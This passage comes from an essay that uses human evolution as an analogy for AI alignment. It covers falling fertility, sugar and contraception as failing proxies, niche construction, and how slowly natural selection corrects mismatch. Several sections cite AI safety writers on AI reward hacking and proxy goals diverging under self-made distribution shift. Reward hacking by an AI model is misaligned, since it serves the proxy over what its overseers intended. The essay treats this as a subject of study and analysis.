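This favours Kaplan's account over the adaptive one, at least in Sweden. The study can't rule out that wealth would save a family line in a famine or war of a kind Sweden has not had since 1915. Parents of large families may also pass on good health or a liking for them, which would hide some of the harm of having many siblings. Still, the gain in grandchildren per child would have to be very large to make up for halving the number of children, and Goodman and colleagues found no sign of one.

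### Births below replacement

A population replaces itself when women have on average about 2.1 children, or slightly more where more people die young. Pew Research Center's *5 facts about global fertility trends* gives these figures, which come from the United Nations:

| Region | Births per woman, 2025 | Fell below replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 4.0 | 2091 (projected) |
| Oceania | 2.1 | 2028 (projected) |
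| Asia | 1.9 | 2019 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.8 | 2014 |
| Northern America | 1.6 | 1972 |
| Europe | 1.4 | 1975 |

In 1950, fertility was above replacement in every region, with 6.5 births per woman in Africa and 5.8 in Latin America. According to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?*, more than two-thirds of people now live in countries where fertility is below replacement.

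World fertility may now be below replacement level too. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a 2026 study in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate the global replacement rate at 2.20, because mortality and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. The UN puts world fertility in 2026 at 2.23. After adding recent birth registrations, the economists get at most 2.19. They accept that the difference is within measurement error and put more weight on the trend. Thailand's rate was 0.87 in 2025, Colombia's 1.01 and Iran's 1.35. According to their abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reprints, most of the decline has come from countries that are not rich, and from women with less money and schooling. That is hard to reconcile with the common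 idea that births fall mainly because educated women have careers.

Most recoveries from low fertility have not lasted. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) counts 55 countries and territories where the fertility rate had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them the rate later recovered by 0.2 or more, but in 32 of those 40 it is now below 1.5 again.

The world's population will keep growing for some time because the large generations born decades ago are still having children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak at about nine billion around 2056, while the UN's main projection puts the peak at 10.29 billion in 2084. Much longer forecasts are very speculative. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) projects ten million people around 2550 by assuming that fertility settles at about 1.35 and stays there for centuries. One reason to doubt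 that assumption is that people from large families make up a growing share of later generations, and Vogl finds that this pushes average fertility back up as it nears replacement.

The claim about populations is therefore true of most countries and probably, by a narrow margin, of the world. This alone does not establish the claim about individuals, since the herd in the drying valley was also below replacement. But it is relevant because births have fallen to these levels while most people had the means to raise more children.

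### Human numbers as a measure of success

Cannell draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with evolution. Measured by the number of copies of their genes, humans outscore a typical great ape species by a factor of more than ten thousand. Individual failures to reproduce don't matter, because in many species only a few individuals reproduce. If intelligence usually led minds away from reproduction, Cannell would also expect archaeologists to have found ruins of other species that became intelligent and then stopped breeding, but they have found none. A commenter replied that intelligence may be rare, in which case there would be few ruins to find.

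The main objection is that selection does not maximise numbers. It makes a gene more common relative to rival versions of the same gene, and that can happen while the whole species declines. Suppose a share p of a population carries gene A, which gives its carriers a reproductive advantage s over everyone else but lowers everybody's reproduction as it spreads. If W is the number of offspring that a non-carrier leaves, the share of carriers in the next generation is

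$$p' = \frac{p(1+s)W}{p(1+s)W + (1-p)W} = \frac{p(1+s)}{1+sp}$$

W cancels out, so gene A spreads at the same rate whether the population is growing or dying out. Sotala gives a similar real case from a textbook. Bushes that evolve trunks shade their neighbours and spread, but once every plant is a tree, they shade one another and all bear less fruit than the bushes did.

A commenter on Cannell's essay replied that relative frequency is a strange measure of success, since a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten would score perfectly if all ten carried it. Cannell argued that species compete, so selection also acts on whole species. The critics accepted this but thought that nearly all the selection that shaped humans happened within the species. If they are right, the species as a whole can't do well or badly on this measure, because the shares of rival genes always add up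 to one.

Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, proposes a still broader measure. Selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas, tools and rocks. Humanity may last a very long time and spread to other galaxies, and Grace finds it surprising that makeshift urges produced a species with such prospects. One commenter called this group selection under another name. Another wasn't surprised, because survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so people would pursue them whether or not their goals matched anything selection had favoured. A third pointed out that the record can't settle which measure is right, because counting copies of people's DNA and counting copies of people themselves both fit everything that has happened so far. If people replaced their DNA with some other material, they would score zero on the first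 measure and could score very highly on the second.

The survival argument also weakens Cannell's case. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre argues that people developed technology for their own reasons, that it gave them power, and that population growth was a temporary by-product. On this view, finding out what people want requires looking at what they do once they no longer need that power. Cannell objects that calling the growth temporary assumes the conclusion, and that only the past counts as evidence.

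Cannell is right that a prediction of future failure can't be evidence for itself. But past population growth is weak evidence about people's drives, because it also depends on what they are able to do. If technology raised the number of children a couple could bring up from two to ten, and each couple had three, the population would grow by half in a generation even though each couple had seven fewer children than they could raise. The population wouldn't shrink until people wanted fewer than two.

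The drives' success so far also doesn't show that they would keep working if people became much more powerful. A commenter on Cannell's essay observed that the more an agent can reshape itself and the world, the more its goal can diverge from the original criterion. People who could move their minds into computers might stop making DNA altogether. Nobody knows whether they would, and the human record so far covers only a small part of the range of power people might have.

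### The claim that the comparison needs

The argument about AI depends on the claim about individuals, that drives which once led people to leave many descendants now lead many people to leave fewer than they could. The Swedish study is the best evidence for this, and low birth rates in places where parents could afford more children also support it.

The claim about aims helps explain why people don't correct the shortfall once they learn about it, but it would be just as true if there were no shortfall. The argument doesn't depend on populations shrinking, since a proxy can fail in a growing population. It also doesn't depend on the claim that the species has failed, which is false if success is measured by numbers and has no clear meaning if it is measured by the relative frequency of genes. Without these claims, the argument is close to the weak one that Sotala accepts. We can't infer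 from it how badly an AI's proxies would fail, or whether human drives stopped serving fitness because people changed their environment or because it changed for other reasons.

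## Whether human intelligence built the environment its drives fail in

There are two ways people could have come to live in a world that doesn't suit their drives. On the external account, the world changed around them, as it does for any species when the climate shifts or a new predator arrives. On the self-made account, people changed the world themselves but kept their old drives. The difference matters for training AI systems because a trainer can plan for external changes without knowing anything about the learner, but to foresee what a learner will build, the trainer has to know what it wants and what it will be able to do.

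Human history contains both kinds of change, so the main candidates are worth examining one at a time: the warming at the end of the last ice age, farming, refined sugar and processed food, contraception, and the long fall in births.

### Evolutionary mismatch

Both accounts describe what biologists call evolutionary mismatch. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) defines this as harm that a trait does in one environment after evolving in another. Its clearest example is the attraction of some water insects to polarised light. In the environment where this trait evolved, the light came from ponds, where the insects needed to lay their eggs. Solar panels reflect polarised light even more strongly than water does, so the insects prefer the panels and lay their eggs there, where the eggs don't survive. When researchers added white borders that don't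 polarise light, the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects.

Lloyd and colleagues set out the evidence that a well-supported case would include:

- The researcher specifies a population and a trait, and ideally shows that the trait is inherited.
- The trait existed in E1. If the claim is that it was useful there, the researcher shows that it raised fitness, and how.
- The trait does harm in E2, and a known mechanism links the trait to the harm.

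They treat confirmation as a matter of degree, since few cases are as easy to test as the solar panels. They count harm to welfare as well as to fitness, so a disease of old age can be a mismatch even if its sufferers have no fewer descendants. That is too broad for the comparison with AI, which depends on drives failing to promote fitness.

The criteria don't cover who turned E1 into E2. Lights from beach houses lure newly hatched sea turtles inland, where they die, but the turtles didn't build the houses. Plants and many microbes capture carbon with an enzyme called RuBisCO. Oxygen interferes with this enzyme, which evolved when the air contained almost none. Microbes then released oxygen into the air as a waste product, so living things themselves created the conditions in which their enzyme works badly. To tell such cases apart, we have to ask what would have happened if the organisms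 had gone on behaving as before.

### Building to suit ourselves

The standard work on how organisms change the selection they face is Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003), *Niche Construction*. They use "niche" to mean all the selection pressures acting on a population, as Laland explains in *Defining niche construction*. Even animals with small brains can change these pressures. Leaf-cutter ants, for example, grow fungus on leaves they carry home, and digging one nest of about a thousand chambers displaced some 40 tonnes of soil.

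A change to the environment has to last to affect evolution. Odling-Smee and colleagues describe two ways it can last. Each generation may make the change again, as spiders do with their webs, or the change may outlive the animals that made it, as when earthworms alter the soil for later earthworms.

Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, criticise the view that people live in modern environments with minds adapted to the Stone Age. They accept that every species lags somewhat behind its environment, but doubt that humans lag unusually far. Their first reason is that people mostly build things that suit them, such as cups that fit a human hand and mouth. Much of what people build also keeps their conditions steady. Clothes and fire, for example, protect people from cold winters, which weakens natural selection for tolerating cold.

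Laland and Brown think people usually solve the problems they create for themselves by changing their environment again. Crowded towns spread typhoid and smallpox, and people eventually responded with drains, clean water and vaccines. Where people find no such solution, natural selection can change their genes instead. Laland and Brown's main evidence that these responses work is that the human population exploded only after people left the environment they evolved in, which would be strange if they were badly suited to the one they had made.

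Population growth is weak evidence here for the same reason it gave Cannell little support. Laland and Brown also wrote that, with notable exceptions, it was an unproven assumption that adaptive behaviour had become disconnected from reproductive success. Six years later, the Swedish study by Goodman and colleagues provided good evidence of such a disconnection. Laland and Brown expected no fall in the human population for the foreseeable future, but forecasters now expect one to begin this century.

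Their first reason is still a good objection to the claim that self-made environments usually harm the people who make them. Most things people build are useful, and examples such as sweets and contraceptives leave out roofs, wells and vaccines. But people build to satisfy their drives, not to raise their fitness. They shape cups to suit the hand and make ice cream to suit the tongue. Once people can make sweetness without nourishment, the habit that Laland and Brown describe will lead them to make it.

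AI safety researcher Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, describes the same habit as a drift towards reward hacking. Ice cream, video games and social media satisfy innate drives more directly than anything available before. Byrnes illustrates this with a story about a designer, Ev, who gave humans their drives 100,000 years ago. She tested the drives in the Africa of that time, where they led people to do roughly what was best for their fitness, then left and came back in 2025. When her other creations surprised her, the cause was usually something external, such as a colder climate. Humans surprised her most, because they had invented so many new things to choose from. Byrnes calls this a "massive self-generated distribution shift".

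The story is an illustration, so its value depends on whether the real history fits it. Byrnes claims that Ev would not have predicted modern humans, not that her design failed. Many different aims could have led her to the same design, and some of them would leave her pleased with how humans turned out.

### Warming and farming

The last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, and the climate became warmer and much steadier. The few million foragers then alive did not cause this change. Over the next several thousand years, people began farming independently in the Middle East, China, the Americas and elsewhere. The climate very probably played a part, since the timing would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence, and many archaeologists think farming was not feasible in the cold, erratic conditions of the ice age.

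Warmth alone wasn't enough, however. The climate was also warm about 125,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* already lived in Africa, but there is no sign that anyone farmed then. Something about people must have changed in between, perhaps their numbers or their knowledge of plants. The warming and the change in people worked together, like the tram tracks and the delivery robot's new route, so neither explains farming on its own.

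No human drive seems to have failed because of the warming itself. Hunger still led people to food, and fear still kept them away from predators. In Lloyd and colleagues' terms, the new environment (E2) is well documented, but there is no trait (T) that did harm in it. The external account is right about the clearest external change, but that change doesn't explain why any drive misfired.

*Genes, Culture, and Agriculture* (O'Brien and Laland, 2012) uses farming as an example of human niche construction. In one case, there is unusually good evidence that farmers changed the selection acting on them. Laland and Brown describe speakers of Kwa languages in West Africa who cleared forest to grow yams. Rain collected in the clearings, mosquitoes bred in the water, and malaria spread. The sickle-cell gene then became more common, because one copy of it gives some protection against malaria. Other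 Kwa speakers, who farmed differently, don't show the same increase. Comparing these neighbours comes fairly close to rerunning history without the change in behaviour.

Milk is another example. Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, as they grow up. Genes that let adults keep this ability are common among peoples with a history of dairying. A cross-cultural comparison cited by Laland and Brown found that dairying spread before the genes did, so herders had changed their own food supply before natural selection adapted their digestion to it.

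People caused these shifts themselves, but the failures were mostly bodily. A person who catches malaria or gets ill from milk isn't competently pursuing a proxy, and is more like the agent that got stuck when experimenters turned its view upside down. Farming also didn't reduce the number of descendants overall. Dairying was worthwhile even when most adults couldn't digest lactose, according to Lloyd and colleagues, and human numbers grew enormously after farming began. Farming shows that people can change the conditions of their own evolution, but not that doing so makes their drives fail.

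### Sugar and processed food

The trait is easy to identify in the case of sweet food. National Geographic (2015) describes babies born with almost no brain above the brain stem who respond to sweetness with what look like expressions of joy. They can't have learned this response from their culture. In E1, the drive led people to fruit and honey.

People made E2. They grew sugar cane, learned to boil its juice into crystals, and from the seventeenth century shipped large quantities of sugar to Europe from plantations worked by enslaved people. Manufacturers later combined it with fat and salt in foods such as Oreos. A change in climate would not have produced these foods. A new wild fruit might conceivably have been as sweet, but foragers hadn't encountered one while selection was shaping their taste.

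Yudkowsky and Soares use a more extreme example, sucralose, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), when people gained more control over their surroundings, they made sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Soares said on Clearer Thinking that little of this would have been visible beforehand, because ancestral humans seemed to eat what was good for them. An observer's only clue might have been how they behaved around honeycomb.

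Sucralose leaves little doubt that people can separate sweetness from the calories it used to indicate. It is harder to show that doing so leaves them with fewer descendants. The ideal test would compare people who like sugar and fat with people who don't, but as Lloyd and colleagues note, researchers can't produce a human who doesn't. They can instead compare populations with different diets. Almost everyone on a modern Western diet has some fatty deposits in the arteries. A person with unusually few by Western standards would have had unusually many on the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, where people ate a largely pre-agricultural diet. But the islanders' lives differed from Western ones in many ways besides how much sugar they ate, and diseased arteries mostly kill people who have already had their children. Cheap calories have also kept alive many children who would otherwise have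 starved.

Laland and Brown accept that the taste for salt, fat and sugar is a genuine lag, but regard it as an exception. In 2006 they suggested that diet pills or other medicine might eventually deal with it. They were partly right. Ozempic suppresses appetite, and Byrnes cites it as an example of people altering a drive they dislike. But Byrnes also cites Adderall, which people take to improve their attention, and hormonal birth control. People use medicine to get what they want, which can move their behaviour either closer to what selection would favour or further from it.

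### Contraception

Contraception lets people have the pleasure of sex without conception, the consequence that made selection favour that pleasure, just as sucralose lets them taste sweetness without the calories. People clearly caused this separation themselves, since they invented contraception and use it to avoid conceiving.

Soares uses the human case to explain why an observer can learn so little about what an animal cares about from its good record in its original environment. One observer of ancestral humans might think that they care about reproduction, while another thinks that they care about things that happen to lead to it. Both would expect cleverer humans to leave more children, so seeing this happen doesn't show which observer is right. Their predictions differ only once humans can invent birth control.

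In *A lot of people want kids*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that whenever a technology has offered humanity more of what it likes, such as tasty food or sex without reproduction, humanity has accepted the bargain. This is partly true of whole societies over centuries, but it's too sweeping for individuals. Byrnes points out that people commonly don't want to hack their own rewards; for example, they don't want to take cocaine. Many people also stop using contraception because they want a child.

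Contraception is also much older than the contrast between ancestral and modern humans suggests. Byrnes notes that some methods existed in Ev's test environment. Long before modern medicine, people limited their families by withdrawal, abstinence, late marriage, prolonged breastfeeding, abortion and, as among the Ache and Ayoreo, infanticide. So selection acted on people who had some control over how many children they raised, though the methods were unreliable, unpleasant or dangerous.

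France is the best-known evidence that these methods could be enough. French fertility began a lasting decline in the second half of the eighteenth century, about a hundred years before most of Europe. Rubber condoms came in the mid-nineteenth century, and no country approved the pill as a contraceptive until 1960. Historians think French couples relied mainly on withdrawal. Even the youngest of the Swedes whom Goodman and colleagues studied were about thirty when the pill arrived. Much of the best evidence that having a small family leaves people with fewer descendants therefore comes from couples who limited their families without the pill.

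Modern methods still make a difference, because they ask less of the people using them. In American surveys, roughly 20% of women who rely on withdrawal become pregnant within a year, compared with about 7% on the pill. Over fifteen years, that comes to about three pregnancies with withdrawal and one with the pill:

$$15 \times 0.20 = 3, \qquad 15 \times 0.07 \approx 1$$

The calculation is crude, since careful couples do better and pregnancies take up time. But it helps explain why a couple in 1800 who didn't much want a third child might have had one anyway, and why a similar couple today probably won't.

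Contraception may reveal a weakness in another drive, the wish for children. For most of human history, sex led to children whether or not a couple particularly wanted them. Sexual desire was enough to start a pregnancy and affection was enough to get the baby looked after, so a separate wish for children may never have had to be strong. With reliable contraception, the number of births depends mainly on that wish. This would explain why people who love their children may still have only one. But the idea is difficult to test, because nobody knows how strongly foragers 50,000 years ago wanted children they didn't yet have.

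### The fall in births

If contraception didn't start the fall in births, something else must have made people want smaller families. In many countries, births fell as more children survived, schooling spread and families moved to towns. A clerk's child, unlike a farmer's, needed years of education before earning anything. But France fits this pattern badly, because its decline began while the country was still mostly rural and before child mortality had fallen much. Historians still disagree about the cause there, and have suggested a weaker Church, new inheritance laws and social ambition.

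Nearly all of these proposed causes are things people did. No external change in climate, disease or food plausibly explains why births fell at different times in countries as different as Sweden, Iran and Thailand. But hardly any of the people responsible were trying to reduce births. Governments built schools to educate children, and doctors vaccinated children to keep them alive. Smaller families were mostly a side effect, as the tram tracks were of the robot's deliveries.

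It is less clear which drive misfired. On Kaplan's theory, it was the desire for status and wealth, and contraception would be the means by which this desire limits births. Contraception has a larger role if the wish for children was always weak. Both explanations could be true, and how they apply probably varies from place to place. Laland and Brown cite mathematical models in which people's own cultural practices help cause small families. These models show that this could happen, but historical evidence is needed to show that it did.

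Whether the change was self-made also depends on whose behaviour is in question. Humanity as a whole made the change itself, but much of what reached a Thai village came from outside, because Thais didn't invent the pill or the factory.

### Intelligence or culture

None of this settles whether human intelligence caused these changes. Byrnes assumes that people 100,000 years ago had much the same anatomy and intelligence as people today. If so, individual intelligence can't explain why sweet shops appeared so late. The difference was how much people had learned from earlier generations.

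Laland and Brown therefore give most of the credit to culture. Other animals have traditions too, such as tool use among chimpanzees and local song dialects among chaffinches, but human knowledge builds on itself more than theirs does. There are no genes for keeping cows, for example, and *Niche construction in the human sciences* also traces cultural practices to general abilities, such as learning from others and teaching. On this view, a person who refines sugar uses a brain that selection shaped for learning and a method that other people worked out.

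Byrnes agrees that knowledge has to accumulate, but thinks this requires people to come up with new ideas and pick out the good ones, as well as pass ideas on. They can pick by experiment, or by judging whether an idea makes sense and fits with what they already know. Byrnes thinks much of the selection depends on this judgement, because people also use it to decide which experiments are worth running. If so, reasoning helps culture accumulate, and it makes little sense to treat the two as rivals.

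The history of artificial sweeteners supports this. Chemists found nearly all the popular ones by accident. A researcher reportedly discovered that sucralose was sweet after mishearing a request to "test" a chlorinated sugar as "taste". The discoverer of acesulfame K licked a finger. Neither reasoned their way to a sweet molecule, but both were working in laboratories that generations of chemists had made possible, and somebody had to see that a sweet powder without calories would sell.

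Making sucralose required both human intelligence and inherited knowledge. Intelligence is a reasonable explanation for why humans made it and chimpanzees didn't, while accumulated culture explains why people made it in the twentieth century and not 50,000 years ago. Organisms can change their own environment without either, as microbes did when they altered the whole atmosphere. Humans added the ability to invent a new environment within a few generations and to design it to appeal to their own drives.

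A child born today inherits all this without having caused any of it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such ecological inheritance is especially important when its effects persist over generations. Some parts of the built world last much longer than others. If everyone stopped buying sweets tomorrow, domesticated sugar cane would survive for a while and the knowledge of how to refine it for much longer, but the sweet shops would close within months. The shops are more like a spider's web than the soil earthworms leave behind, because living people have to keep remaking them.

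The people whose drives fail in the environment are often not the ones who built it. The workers who cut sugar cane ate little of the sugar, and a child who wants a chocolate bar had no part in designing it. Food companies sell more when they find flavours that people can't resist. Calling this environment "self-made" is accurate for the human lineage, partly accurate for adults now alive, and wrong for a newborn.

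### A verdict on each case

| Change | Who brought it about | Drive that misfired | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming after the ice age | Nobody | None known | Strong that the change was external |
| Farming | Farmers, once the climate allowed it | None clearly; bodies met new diseases and foods | Strong that people caused the shift; their numbers rose |
| Sugar and processed food | Growers, refiners and manufacturers | The taste for sweetness | Strong on the cause; good on harm to health; weak on lost descendants |
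| Contraception | Its inventors and users, over a very long time | Sexual desire | Strong on the cause; good that modern methods reduce births, though they didn't start the fall |
| The fall in births | Many people, mostly without intending it | Perhaps the desire for status, or too weak a wish for children | Good on lost descendants, at least in Sweden; weak on which change was responsible |

In every case where a drive seems to have failed, people had created the conditions it failed in. The external account best fits the warming, where no drive failed. But the evidence for the self-made account is uneven. The history is clearest for sugar, but hardly anyone has shown that sugar leaves people with fewer descendants. There is good evidence that the fall in births does, but researchers still can't say with much confidence which of the many changes people made caused it.

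## Why natural selection lags behind a changing environment

Natural selection still acts on people today. If a taste for sugar or a weak wish for children now leaves people with fewer descendants, selection should eventually change both. But in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that selection was far too slow to keep up. On this account, human drives kept serving fitness long after farming began. Then contraception and much other technology arrived "in one very fast burst" compared with the speed of selection, and many of the conditions that had kept those drives useful stopped holding at about the same time.

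The claim compares two speeds, and biologists have measured both.

### Trailing a moving target

Great tits do best if their chicks hatch while caterpillars are plentiful. As springs have warmed, caterpillars have appeared earlier, so the best day to lay eggs has also moved earlier. Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, describe the standard model of a population whose best trait value moves over time. The model builds on work by Michael Lynch and Russell Lande in the early 1990s, and in 1995 Bürger and Lynch used it to estimate how long such a population would survive.

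In the model, an individual's chance of survival falls along a bell curve as its trait gets further from the best value. V measures the width of that curve (plus the variation in the trait that isn't inherited), so a large V means that mistakes cost little. G is the genetic variance, the part of the variation that parents pass on. In each generation selection closes a fraction G/(G+V) of the gap between the population's average and the best value. Meanwhile the best value moves by k. If L is the gap, then

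$$L_{t+1} = \left(1-\frac{G}{G+V}\right)L_t + k$$

At first the gap is small, so selection closes very little of it. The gap grows until the part that selection closes in each generation equals k, and then it stays the same:

$$L^* = k\,\frac{G+V}{G} \approx \frac{kV}{G} \quad \text{when } V \text{ is much larger than } G$$

Suppose that for laying dates G is 10 and V is 200, both in days squared, and the best date moves half a day earlier per generation. Selection closes 1/21 of the gap each generation, so the birds end up laying 10.5 days late. They stay that far behind because their laying date is then moving only as fast as the best date.

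If the season moves too fast, the birds die out. When each parent produces b young, the highest speed the population can stand is roughly

$$k_c \approx G\sqrt{\frac{2\ln b}{V}}$$

With two young per parent, half the young have to survive to replace their parents. In the example, survival falls below half when the birds are about 16 days late, so the critical speed is about 0.8 days per generation. If the best laying date moved by a full day per generation, the population would start to shrink after about 30 generations. By then its actual laying date would be moving by more than three-quarters of a day per generation, so an observer could easily believe that the population was keeping up.

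Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) give the same warning about real species in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*. They simulated about 120,000 populations with characteristics taken from studies of wild ones. Only 5% kept up with their environment for all 240,000 generations. A typical population could sustain a change of at most about 2–4% of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals differ) per generation. Breeders have changed fruit flies by about 20% of a standard deviation per generation, but experiments of this kind typically remove 80–95% of the animals each time and then restore their numbers.

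Pagel and colleagues think species with generations longer than about four years are especially at risk from climate change. Human generations last nearly thirty years. If selection moved a human trait by 3% of a standard deviation per generation, moving it by one standard deviation would take 33 generations, or about 900 years.

The formula for the gap multiplies the speed of change by (G+V)/G. This factor is a number of generations, and it can serve as a simple measure of correction time, meaning how long an outer optimiser needs to detect a failing proxy and change the learner. In the example it is 21 generations, or about 42 years for a bird that breeds at two and 570 years for people. The factor also rises with V, so selection takes longest to correct the mistakes that reduce fitness least. If sugar mostly harms people who have already raised their children, selection would be slow to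 weaken the taste for it even if food never changed again.

The critical speed is less informative about humans, whose numbers rose while their environment changed. Food and medicine kept more of their children alive, which in the model is like increasing b. A larger b lets a population survive faster change, but b doesn't appear in the formula for the gap. People can therefore thrive while their drives fall far behind their environment.

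### How fast a single gene can spread

Laying dates depend on many genes. For a single gene, the earlier formula for gene A, whose carriers have a reproductive advantage s, gives a simple rule. If a share p of the population carries the gene, the odds p/(1−p) are multiplied by 1+s in each generation. The time it takes to go from 1% to 99% is then

$$t \approx \frac{\ln 99 - \ln\frac{1}{99}}{s} \approx \frac{9.2}{s} \text{ generations}$$

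A gene whose carriers leave 5% more offspring needs about 184 generations to spread through a population. In humans, at 27 years per generation, that is roughly 5,000 years. The peppered moth breeds once a year, so the same change would take it less than two centuries. The moth changed even faster than that, and the review *Rapid Evolutionary Adaptation in Response to Selection on Quantitative Traits* notes that very strong selection on one gene may explain why.

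The contraceptive pill has been in use since 1960, or about two and a half generations. In that time, a gene that gave its carriers 5% more children would have spread from 1% of people to 1.1%. Even one that gave them 50% more would still be below 3%.

Sotala makes an objection in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that could apply to Yudkowsky's "burst". Farming societies had developed taboos against older ways of limiting family size, such as infanticide. Modern contraception let people get around those taboos, which in Sotala's view brought them closer to the conditions foragers had lived in. Even if that is right, it does little to weaken the claim about speed. Counting from when French births began to fall, instead of from the introduction of the pill, gives about nine generations, in which the gene with a 5% advantage would reach only 1.5%.

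Farming, by contrast, began more than 10,000 years ago, at least twice as long as a gene with a 5% advantage needs to go from a frequency of 1% to 99%. If selection can correct for changes that people make, the DNA of farmers should contain evidence of it.

### What selection did after farming began

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, looked for it in 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. They tested whether each gene variant had become steadily more or less common over time, beyond what migration and chance would explain. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had very probably been at work over the past 10,000 years. Some of the changes were large:

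| Gene variant | Effect today | Change in frequency | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HLA-DQB1* | Two copies make coeliac disease about 19 times likelier | About 0% to 20% | Last 4,000 years |
| *ABO*, type B | Blood group B | About 0% to 10% | Last 6,000 years |
| *CCR5-Δ32* | Two copies give complete resistance to HIV-1 | About 2% to 8% | 6,000 to 2,000 years ago |
| *TYK2* | Two copies greatly raise the risk of tuberculosis | About 0% to 9%, then down to 3% | Up to 3,000 years ago, then since |

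Selection was active but slow, with a median strength of 0.86%. Akbari and colleagues measure this strength over two generations of 29 years each, so the rule above becomes 18.4/s, and a variant of median strength would need about 62,000 years to go from 1% to 99%. The *TYK2* variant also shows that selection can favor a variant for thousands of years and then act against it, possibly because different diseases were common at different times.

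In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) studied five regions of the world and also found that genes rarely spread through a whole population. Their three strongest signals of selection were all plausibly responses to farmed food and drink. One was the gene that lets European adults digest milk. Selection for it was strong until about 100 generations ago and then faded. Another, found in both Europe and East Asia, affects how the body makes certain fatty acids and may suit a diet with more plants.

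The third example is closer to a drive. In East Asia, selection favoured a variant of *ADH1B* that makes people process alcohol poorly, and this selection grew stronger between 150 and 100 generations ago. In Europe, Akbari and colleagues found selection for an *ADH1B* variant associated with a lower risk of alcoholism. People made alcohol, and selection may then have made some of them less inclined to drink it. But nobody has established which of the gene's effects selection acted on, or whether it was the same effect in both regions.

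Appetites probably depend on many genes, each with a small effect. Researchers can add these effects into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from a person's DNA. Akbari and colleagues found that the score for body fat fell by about one standard deviation in 10,000 years. One possible reason is that genes for storing fat helped foragers through lean times but became harmful when food was more regular. If so, selection has been correcting an old adaptation to scarcity at about 0.3% of a standard deviation per generation. However, scores based on modern Europeans may not predict ancient people's traits accurately. The genes that lowered this score also overlap heavily with those that raised scores for schooling and income, so it is hard to tell which trait selection acted on.

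This overlap also makes correction slower. Bürger and Krall simulated genes that affect two traits at once, one whose best value moves and one whose best value stays fixed. The population died out sooner than when the genes affected only the moving trait, because many of the changes that improved one trait made the other worse. That gives some support to Yudkowsky's point about many conditions failing together, since selection can't correct each trait independently.

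Natural selection can also be so slow that its correction arrives after the problem has gone. *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system* (2026) reports that selection strengthened people's immune defences over the past 10,000 years, as infectious disease became a heavier burden. People have since made their surroundings much cleaner. Some researchers suspect that asthma and similar conditions come from immune systems still suited to dirtier surroundings.

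### What selection is doing now

In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), Kong, Frigge and colleagues measured natural selection in living people, using a polygenic score for how long people stay in education and a family tree covering nearly everyone in Iceland. Among 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975, women had 0.084 fewer children for each standard deviation increase in the score, and men had 0.054 fewer. Most of this difference came from starting families later. Leaving out children born to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger removed the link.

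The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, or 3% of a standard deviation per generation. That is close to the fastest change that Pagel and colleagues think a typical species can sustain. It is also about fifteen times faster than the rise that Akbari and colleagues found in a similar score over 10,000 years, though the two scores are only roughly comparable. So selection has responded to modern life in Iceland, but partly by favouring people who have children young. Selection need not strengthen the wish for children if something else also leads to more of them.

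Selection pressure can also vary within a population. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* finds that selection on education ran in opposite directions in women and men, as several Nordic studies had found. Because sons and daughters inherit from both parents, these opposing pressures partly cancel out.

The most optimistic forecast of a correction comes from Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. Twin and family studies in countries where births have already fallen attribute roughly 20–40% of the variation in family size to genes. Before births fell, the figure seems to have been close to zero. Selection had presumably removed most genetic differences that affected family size, and new conditions then exposed others, because people with different genes respond differently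 to contraception or careers. In Bürger and Krall's simulations, genetic variance similarly grows once the best value of a trait starts to move, provided the population is large. A change in the environment can therefore somewhat speed up adaptation to it.

Collins and Page work out the size of the effect with an equation that breeders use:

$$\Delta f = h^2(\theta - f)$$

Here f is the average number of children per woman, h² is the share of the variation due to genes, and θ is the size of the family the average child comes from. Large families contain more children, so θ is larger than f. If family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, θ is exactly f+1. With h² at 0.3, fertility should therefore rise by 0.3 children per generation. A country with 1.5 children per woman would return to 2.1 in two generations.

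Adding this to the United Nations' forecasting method raised projected world fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 births per woman, and world population in 2100 from 11.3 to 12.4 billion. Even so, the predicted recovery is much slower than the fall, which in Latin America and the Caribbean was about 1.4 births per woman per generation between 1950 and 2025.

The forecast also assumes that the other causes of falling births will run out. *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that Collins and Page assume the underlying decline will soon stop near replacement level, while other researchers think it could go much lower. Most recoveries from very low fertility have not lasted, which is a reason for caution. Collins and Page accept that cultural change could make the rise faster or slower than they predict. Their model gives good reason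 to expect selection to push births upwards, but not to expect it to outweigh the other causes within a few generations.

### When the population sets the speed

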